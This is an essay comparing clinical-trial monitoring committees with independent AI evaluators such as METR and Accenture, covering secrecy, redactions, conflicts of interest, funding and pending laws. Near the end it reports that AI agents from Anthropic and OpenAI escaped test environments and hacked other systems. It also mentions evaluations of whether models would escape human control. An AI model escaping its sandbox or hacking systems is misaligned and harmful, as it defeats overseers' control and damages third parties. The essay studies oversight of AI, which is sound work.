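There is some direct evidence that this happens. Green, Fleming and O'Fallon (1987) compared cancer trials run by two research groups. One group limited interim results to monitoring committees, while the other had neither the committees nor the limit. The group without committees had more trouble with enrolment and with how it reported results. Green and colleagues recommended giving interim results only to a multidisciplinary committee, partly because investigators who see unreliable early data draw their own conclusions and stop recruiting.

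The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. But it measured what happened to real trials, unlike the surveys and expert panels behind most committee rules.

According to Fleming (2008), secrecy should last until the trial has met its primary objectives. Trial teams don't always comply, particularly when they have complete results on some short-term outcome. A team testing a cancer surgery, for example, may know how quickly patients recovered years before it knows how many survived.

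### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested Contrave, a weight-loss pill combining naltrexone and bupropion, in about 8,900 overweight or obese people at raised risk of heart disease. The manufacturer, Orexigen Therapeutics, had to show the FDA that the pill didn't cause heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. The trial was due to run until 378 of these events had occurred. After about a quarter of them, Orexigen could use the interim results to apply for approval if they ruled out a doubling of the risk.

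The results at the first look easily met that standard, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo. Only a few people were supposed to know these results, but more than 100 found out. The FDA approved the pill in September 2014 but required a new heart-safety trial because so many people knew LIGHT's results.

In March 2015, a patent and a company filing with US securities regulators made the figures public. The pill appeared to cut the rate of these events by 41 percent, and Orexigen's share price jumped. Two months later, the trial's leaders announced that it was stopping and released the halfway results.

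| Released | Events so far | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 94 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 |
| May 2015 | 192 | 0.88 | 0.66 to 1.17 |
| March 2016 (final) | 243 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 1.22 |

Between the first look and the second, 55 people on the drug had an event, compared with 43 on placebo. The apparent benefit came entirely from the first quarter of the data.

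The first result was also weaker than it looked. Its z of about 2.5 would pass an ordinary test, but the alpha-spending formula would require about 4.3 that early in a trial. The investigators had planned that analysis to rule out harm, so they had no reason to treat it as a test of benefit.

The leak probably didn't cause the reversal, since lucky early results tend to fade anyway. But it helped end the trial with only 64 percent of the planned events, too few to show whether the pill met the FDA's stricter long-term safety standard.

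### AstraZeneca's outdated figures

A monitoring committee can keep interim data confidential and still object when a sponsor describes the results misleadingly. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the US. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February.

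The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data, which put the figure between 69 and 74 percent. The board wrote to AstraZeneca and the government agencies involved in the trial, complaining that the company had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent and complete. Shortly after midnight, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases announced that the board was concerned about outdated information. Two days later, AstraZeneca published an updated estimate of 76 percent, based on 190 cases. The trial's later journal article put it at 74 percent.

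The correction was small and would hardly have changed anyone's decision to use the vaccine. The public dispute may have damaged confidence in the vaccine more than the original figure did. But the board couldn't know how AstraZeneca would handle a bigger discrepancy, and it didn't have to publish anything itself because it told a government agency that could see the problem and was free to speak publicly.

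### How long the secrets last

Secrecy in a trial protects the result, so it can mostly end once the result is known. Dimairo and colleagues ask teams that run adaptive trials to report their interim results afterwards and to explain how they kept those results confidential.

Most secrecy in AI evaluation protects trade secrets or, as Anthropic points out, keeps useful information from malicious actors, and both reasons for secrecy still apply after the evaluation ends.

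| Secret | What the secrecy protects | When it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Interim results of a trial | The trial's conclusions | When the trial ends |
| Questions in a safety test | The test's usefulness | When evaluators stop using the test |
| A way past a filter | The public | When the developer has fixed it |
| Training methods | The developer's lead over rivals | When rivals have caught up, which may be hard to tell |
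| Details of how to make a weapon | The public | Possibly never |

Test questions are the closest match to interim results, because leaking either one changes what was supposed to be measured. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, perhaps without meaning to, and a model trained on published transcripts of a test may recognise the test later. But evaluators own their tests and can decide when to release them. METR, for example, eventually publishes much of its methodology and many of its tasks.

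By contrast, a developer usually decides when its training methods stop being secret, and it has no obvious reason to ever say that they have.

### Codenames, need-to-know groups and secure computers

Most evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that lets the developer sue if they reveal what they learned. This discourages deliberate leaks but does little to prevent accidental ones, so evaluators also need day-to-day precautions.

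In a February 2026 account of its precautions, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. The name of each chat channel and document starts with its level, so nobody has to remember it. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can run the model or read its output, and they use a private copy of METR's code.

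New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and warns staff about less obvious ways to give something away:

- putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry, which then appears on the screen outside the meeting room;
- betting on a public prediction market about something they know from work;
- telling people that METR doesn't have access to a model, because a refusal to answer the same question about another model then suggests that it does.

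The technical precautions include logins only from approved devices, limits on which programs can run on staff computers, automatic alerts about unusual behaviour, and security tests at least once a year.

Attackers have already targeted at least one evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

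These precautions also restrict what evaluators can say. METR tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Staff may say that a company's safety framework lacks a particular component if the public can check this, but they shouldn't say, except in official statements, that no company has a model close to some level of ability. The rule is sensible because a remark like that reveals something about every company whose models METR has seen. But it means the outsiders who know a developer best can't casually correct its misleading claims. They have to use an official report, which the developer may be able to redact.

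Working at the developer's offices reduces the risk of leaks further, since the records never leave the company's computers. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works this way. But evaluators may then have no copies of what they saw, and if the company later disputes their account, they would have at most their notes to support it.

For remote testing, Tlaie and Farrell favour hardware that hides data, such as a secure enclave. In principle, a developer could load its weights into the enclave, an evaluator could load its secret questions, and only the scores would come out. Neither side would have to trust the other with its secrets. But this suits tests with automatic scoring much better than open-ended work such as reading logs, where the evaluator doesn't know in advance what to look for.

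### Vetoes and redactions

What evaluators may publish depends on the terms they agree with the developer.

| Term | What it allows | What it means for readers |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The developer can stop publication altogether | They may never know that a review took place |
| Right to redact | The developer can remove non-public information | They may get the verdict without the reasons |
| Right to redact within agreed categories | The developer can remove only certain kinds of information | They are better protected, depending on who interprets the categories |
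| Evaluator's right to comment on redactions | The evaluator can say whether the missing material mattered | They know how much they have to take on trust |

Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review of its August risk report or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology, but changed none of their conclusions. A published review can therefore be honest even if the developer could have vetoed it.

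But a developer's veto can make published reviews misleading as a group, even if each one is honest. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 30 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of those 30. The public then sees 85 reviews, of which 15, or about 18 percent, are unfavourable, when the true share is 30 percent. Evaluators may also soften their criticism to avoid a veto, which would be even harder to detect.

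A right to redact distorts this overall picture less, because readers still learn that the review took place and usually what it concluded. But the developer could remove only the evidence against itself.

The evaluator's right to comment on redactions is a good remedy for this. In its two November 2026 reports on Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can then tell whether they can rely on the published argument or whether most of the best evidence is missing and the conclusion rests largely on METR's judgement. But the evaluator can't always explain what is missing. METR found some redactions in its acceleration assessment hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

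This right covers only redactions, but a developer can also write a report without the evidence readers would need to check it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR didn't assess whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

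### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example so far of a public verdict based mostly on private evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

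Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed the withdrawal and a conflict of interest involving one of its own team members.

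The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before it

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
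| Benchmark analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the results spanned the whole range in the second row, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

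METR had two explanations for the lower figure with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic would have sped up less than its scores suggest.

The overall judgement draws on the private evidence and compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the judgement, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

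METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, but much less sure about the 80 percent. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because people can run experiments much faster without the company's models improving nearly as fast.

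METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR said the redactions meant the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

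The part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish was still useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Readers can see from what METR published that this argument fails once the internal models' scores are included.

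METR also corrected the claim in Anthropic's public August report that Anthropic's research was not yet going twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

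This was much like AstraZeneca's case. The company's statement was defensible, but someone with the full data could see that it gave too favourable an impression. AstraZeneca published new figures within three days because a government agency with the same information could embarrass it immediately, whereas readers of Anthropic's August report had to wait until November.

### Whether a private verdict is enough

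Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes the strongest case for showing other scientists the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people talk too much about verifying developers' safety claims, when most of those claims are too vague to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict on that risk is a scientific judgement that others need the evidence to check. Other scientists may have to trust evaluators to report honestly what they saw, but they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it.

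Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which is hard now because system cards leave out the practical details and legal and social barriers discourage companies from sharing them privately. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help set safety standards. Everyone could also tell good evaluators from lazy or overly friendly ones, which is nearly impossible when evaluators publish only a verdict.

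METR's own work supports the last point. METR caught errors in Anthropic's risk reports by checking the evidence behind them, but nobody outside the two organizations can check the evidence behind the redacted parts of METR's November assessment. METR's team disagreed about the acceleration, so some outsiders would presumably have sided with the minority if they had seen all the evidence.

In clinical trials, too, a monitoring committee's private judgement is enough to decide whether the trial should continue, but doctors expect published results before they start prescribing the drug.

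Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the missing evidence made them harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This objection is serious for safety as well as commercial reasons. If the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing what made it accelerate could make the danger worse. Cotra wants public reports to help companies copy one another's methods, but a company could copy a better training method from the same report as easily as a better way to monitor its AI agents.

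A developer may also grant access only if it can redact the report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if they were necessary to get the report. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have withheld some of the evidence from METR or refused the assessment altogether. The public would then have lacked an informed verdict as well as the evidence.

Cotra and McCandlish disagree less than it seems. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some intellectual property. She thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to her ideal, although METR published an account of its methods without its prompts or code. McCandlish's objection is convincing for a description of how Anthropic trains its models, but weaker for broad figures such as an overall estimate of algorithmic progress, from which a rival could learn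 how well Anthropic was doing but not what methods it used. It would be reasonable to make developers justify redacting such figures while letting them keep their methods secret by default.

### Who else could read the full report

Evaluators could also publish a redacted report and give the full version to someone other than the developer. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should want METR's full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might get the evidence once, but Congress would need to keep issuing new ones as the models changed.

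A regulator with a standing right to read full reports would be in much the same position as the FDA after a trial. It could state whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusion, and whether the developer's public account was fair, without having to publish what it read. If Anthropic had known in August that a government agency was reading both versions of its risk report, it might have written "roughly two" from the start.

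Giving the full report to the developer's board of directors is easier to arrange, since the board is already entitled to the company's secrets. This would at least stop managers from filtering bad news. But directors have a duty to the company, and investors and customers may react badly to criticism, so the board's approval would do little to reassure the public.

A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could also read the redacted evidence and publish a short opinion. This would address Cotra's concern about judgement better than a regulator without technical staff could. If two teams estimated accelerations of 1.3 and 2 from the same private data, readers would learn how much the estimate depended on the evaluator.

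Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, as LIGHT showed. But LIGHT's results reached more than 100 people in and around a company that stood to profit from them. Letting five officials read a report on a secure computer would be much less risky, and they would need METR's analysis of the evidence, not the model's weights or code.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators and their access. The proposal could include a right for a government body to read evaluators' full reports.

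Redactions could also expire, as secrecy does in trials. The evaluator would publish a hash of the full report on the same day as the redacted version. After, say, 18 months, it would publish the full report unless the developer persuaded an independent reviewer that a particular passage was still dangerous or valuable. Anyone could then use the hash to check that nobody had altered the report. Weapons details would stay secret, but many commercial secrets would probably be out of date by then, especially if the models really are improving at twice the old rate.

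## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the evaluator

Evaluators who depend on a developer for money or access have a reason to go easy on it, however much evidence they see. Trial committees have the same problem, and their rules allow more dependence than an outsider might expect.

### The rules for trial committees

The company that runs a drug trial usually chooses the committee's members, draws up their contracts and pays them. Fleming and colleagues accept this but suggest some separation between the company and the committee. For example, the academic researchers who lead the trial could recruit the members, and the centre that handles the trial's data could pay them.

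Calis and colleagues say committee members should declare any new conflicts of interest at every meeting, including ties that only appear to be conflicts. Some ties disqualify a person, but others, such as having served on a committee for another of the sponsor's drugs, usually need only be disclosed, because banning every tie would leave too few qualified people. Beliefs are a concern as well as money, since a scientist who has spent 20 years defending a theory may find it hard to watch it fail. Calis and colleagues also want committees to meet somewhere neutral, not at the sponsor's offices or a lavish hotel.

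There is no agreement on which ties are acceptable. Ellenberg asks whether a committee member may own any shares in the company, run another trial of its drug, or give paid talks for it. Committees often exclude such people, but not always. Even the experts who write the rules have ties to industry. Eight drug and device companies helped fund the meeting that led to Fleming and colleagues' paper, and several of its authors listed work for a dozen or so companies.

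Contracts can also weaken a committee. Many companies give members the same contract they give to consultants who help develop products. Fleming and colleagues object to several clauses about indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and damages:

- the member has to indemnify the sponsor;
- the sponsor covers the member only if the member uses the sponsor's lawyers;
- the sponsor can refuse to pay if the member was negligent, and the contract doesn't say who decides.

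One proposal is for sponsors to cover committee members' legal liability unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Patients might sue a committee for letting a trial continue, and investors might sue it for stopping one. A member who fears losing their house may not think clearly about either decision. A few people on the expert panel feared that full cover would encourage reckless advice, but most disagreed.

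AI evaluators have similar worries about being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

The rules are much vaguer about when members may speak up. Their confidentiality agreements usually last well beyond the trial. Fleming and colleagues ask what members can do if they think the sponsor is misleading patients or the public, and mention mediation, but don't settle the question. AstraZeneca's monitoring board could write to government agencies that were already involved in its vaccine trial, an option that a committee whose only contact is the company doesn't have. A sentence in the contract that lets members talk to a regulator regardless of its other terms would fix most of this problem, and AI evaluators could ask for the same.

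### The VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial began in 1999 and compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main aim was to see whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. It did, but it also seemed to cause heart attacks. In the final count, 20 people on Vioxx had had one, compared with 4 on naproxen.

The monitoring board had let the trial continue after seeing signs of trouble. In 2006, the US broadcaster National Public Radio (NPR) reported from internal documents that by November 1999, 79 people on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the two drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 trials.

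According to NPR, the board's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. Before the trial ended, he also agreed to consult for Merck for 12 days at $5,000 a day.

The board's decision may still have been reasonable. VIGOR had no placebo arm, so the board couldn't tell whether Vioxx was harming people's hearts or naproxen was protecting them, and the trial had only a few months to run. Ellenberg points out that nobody can prove whether a tie like the chair's affected a judgement. Readers therefore can't trust even a sound decision from someone with such ties, which is a good reason to avoid them. Telling the sponsor about them does little to help, because the sponsor is the party least likely to object.

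Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the monitoring committee of a later, placebo-controlled trial advised stopping it.

Some people have proposed that an independent public body choose committee members. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find the right experts for every industry trial. She suggests that the FDA, or a single ethics board covering the whole trial, could instead check the company's list and reject members who are too close to the company.

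### When the sponsor disagrees

A committee should send its recommendation to senior people who can act on it, not to the staff who run the trial day to day. Calis and colleagues prefer committees to reach consensus without voting. If members still disagree, the committee can describe the disagreement without saying who held which view.

If the sponsor rejects the committee's advice, it should explain why to the ethics boards and any regulator. An ethics board can then withdraw its approval, and the FDA can order the trial to stop. So the committee doesn't need a veto, because these bodies have one and will hear about the dispute.

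AI evaluators can also only advise, but in the US there is usually nobody with that power to tell. When Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally, Anthropic could have ignored the advice without explaining itself to anyone. (It retrained the model.)

Giving evaluators a veto is one possible remedy, but they would then take much of the blame for any accident, and developers would have far more reason to pressure them or choose lenient ones. The science may not be ready either, as the UK's AI Security Institute thought when it declined to certify systems as safe. Anthropic's position in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

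For now, requiring developers to explain themselves seems better than giving evaluators a veto. A developer that released a model against an evaluator's advice would have to send a regulator the advice and its own reasons for releasing the model within, say, two days. This would add almost no work for a careful developer. But it would be pointless unless the regulator could block the release.

### What METR depends on

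METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. It also receives some government money, including support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

With enough donations, METR could presumably replace some of its free model use by paying for public models. It couldn't buy access to unreleased models or internal records, so a developer has much more power over METR through that access than through free usage.

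In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company. It also disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but readers can't tell how much to adjust its findings in response. Someone who learns of the job talks doesn't know whether to change the estimated speed-up from 2 to 2.1. It would be more useful to limit the role of the evaluator involved. The main US heart associations do this on the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator in job talks could explain technical points to colleagues but have no say in the conclusions.

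Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic for any of this to be enough. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

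The social ties are a weakness, but they are hard to avoid because the few people who understand frontier models mostly know each other. The power to end access seems worse because it applies to every evaluator, including those with no social ties to the industry.

### Anthropic's paid evaluator

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that to be independent they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

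A month before it published those criteria, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

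Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, since even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use AI. If its evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, they would be criticising a product that their firm relies on and presumably recommends to clients.

A firm's size also gives it only limited protection against pressure from a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a huge client for the office that audited it. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both companies collapsed.

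On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree, which would make one evaluator's conflict of interest less of a problem. Anthropic is at least partly doing this, since it also works with METR and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

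### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. The forum's main standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Two of the conditions are that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

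*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism, comparing AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science.

| Situation | What AEF-1 does | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it | |
| The evaluator left the developer last year, or is discussing a job there | No specific question | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
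| A rival developer controls the evaluator | Requires disclosure of the rival's shares, but doesn't expressly ban control | The heart associations count ties to makers of competing products |
| The evaluator hopes for access next time | No specific question | |

The third row may already apply to Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow it to continue the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

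The second row has had practical effects. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment despite the job talks, which it disclosed elsewhere in the same report. But Bak-Coleman found that a former OpenAI employee had contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report doesn't mention the earlier job.

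These gaps look easy to close. AEF-1 could add two questions, one about the past four years and one about any job talks, which would be a small addition to a 19-page document. But disclosing the hope of future access would give readers no new information, because every evaluator has that hope.

Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the forum itself in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Many of the forum's members share funders and board members, and some of their leaders used to work for AI companies. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

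Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods during which people who leave a developer can't audit it and people who leave an auditor can't join a company they audited. The second restriction is probably more important. Former employees may have grudges or loyalties, but they also know where to look for problems, while hoping for a job at the company only gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. However, few people can do this work, and a two-year ban on joining a developer might deter some of them from becoming evaluators.

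### Who should pay

An evaluator that wants to be hired again has to weigh honesty against future income. In an invented example, a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes for five more years of work. A harsh verdict would raise its chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, so the expected cost of honesty is:

0.3 × 5 × $2 million = $3 million

Suppose an evaluator would protect $3 million of future income by softening a verdict, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone would discover it. A firm that cared only about money would soften the verdict unless discovery would cost it more than $60 million. If checks on its work raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a cost of just over $6 million would be enough to keep it honest. Most evaluators presumably care about more than money, but the example shows that it would help to break the link between their verdicts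 and their future income, or to check their work.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good experimental evidence for doing both. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of nearly 500 factories for a new system. These factories were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

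Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory's reading as legal, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered. A measurement of smoke is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model might deceive people. Still, the experiment compared real auditors under two systems, which nobody has done for AI.

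Several proposals would separate AI evaluators' pay from the companies they judge:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* | Frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum helps to start | The industry could still cut the budget of a fund that annoyed it |
| Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) | An independent clearinghouse accredits evaluators and funds them | Everything depends on who runs the clearinghouse |
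| Brundage and colleagues | A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" can take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government approves its standards | It checks the auditors' work but doesn't by itself change who pays them |

The last proposal copies the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The board inspects accounting firms and can punish them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so Congress mostly chose to have auditors checked rather than change who pays them. Brundage and colleagues want to do both. They say alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study, and they would standardise contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

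A levy would avoid the weakness in the first proposal, because developers couldn't threaten to stop paying contributions set by law. But a neutral fund wouldn't give evaluators the right to see a model, and METR's position shows that access can matter more than pay.

### Laws, bills and pledges

By September 2026, state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and AI companies had all proposed some form of outside assessment, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The table compares the most important measures as they stood in early December.

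| Measure | Status | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator is promised | Who can act on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with the Commission's powers over general-purpose models applying since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | Access through the developer's interface and other technical means, including source code | The Commission, which can restrict a model or fine its developer |
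| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Presumably the developer | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The state can enforce the duty to be audited |
| White House accord | Companies signed it in September 2026 | The companies | A pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | The companies |
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | None has passed | A new federal regulator would set up evaluations | Depends on the bill; one puts government evaluators inside companies | The government could block dangerous models |
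| Amodei's plan | A proposal from November 2026 | Not settled | Outside testing, and evaluators inside developers | The government could block risky training |

The EU's system comes closest to what trials have. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer can't choose them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

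The Act is vague about how much the Commission's evaluators can see. Draft rules would make this much clearer, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The April draft covers model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The institute thinks this would also reduce the risk of long court battles over access. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

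The Commission may soon use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the first audits are more than a year away. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the law could recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

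*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly as the FDA does for drugs. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

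Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls for mandatory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Companies rarely ask for a regulator that could block their own training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let big companies shape rules to suit themselves. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would help Anthropic, so the details deserve close scrutiny. Even so, a regulator that can block Anthropic's training runs would be a stronger check than an evaluator Anthropic can dismiss.

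### Companies, nonprofits or governments

Commercial firms can grow fastest. If a new law required audits of every frontier developer next year, a firm like Accenture could hire and train hundreds of people, while METR has struggled to staff its current work. Large firms can also pay damages if they are negligent. The weakness of commercial firms is that they want the next contract, and often other business, from the same client.

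Nonprofits have less reason to please a client. METR has published several verdicts unfavorable to Anthropic, including one that called a risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. But donations are unpredictable, and donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

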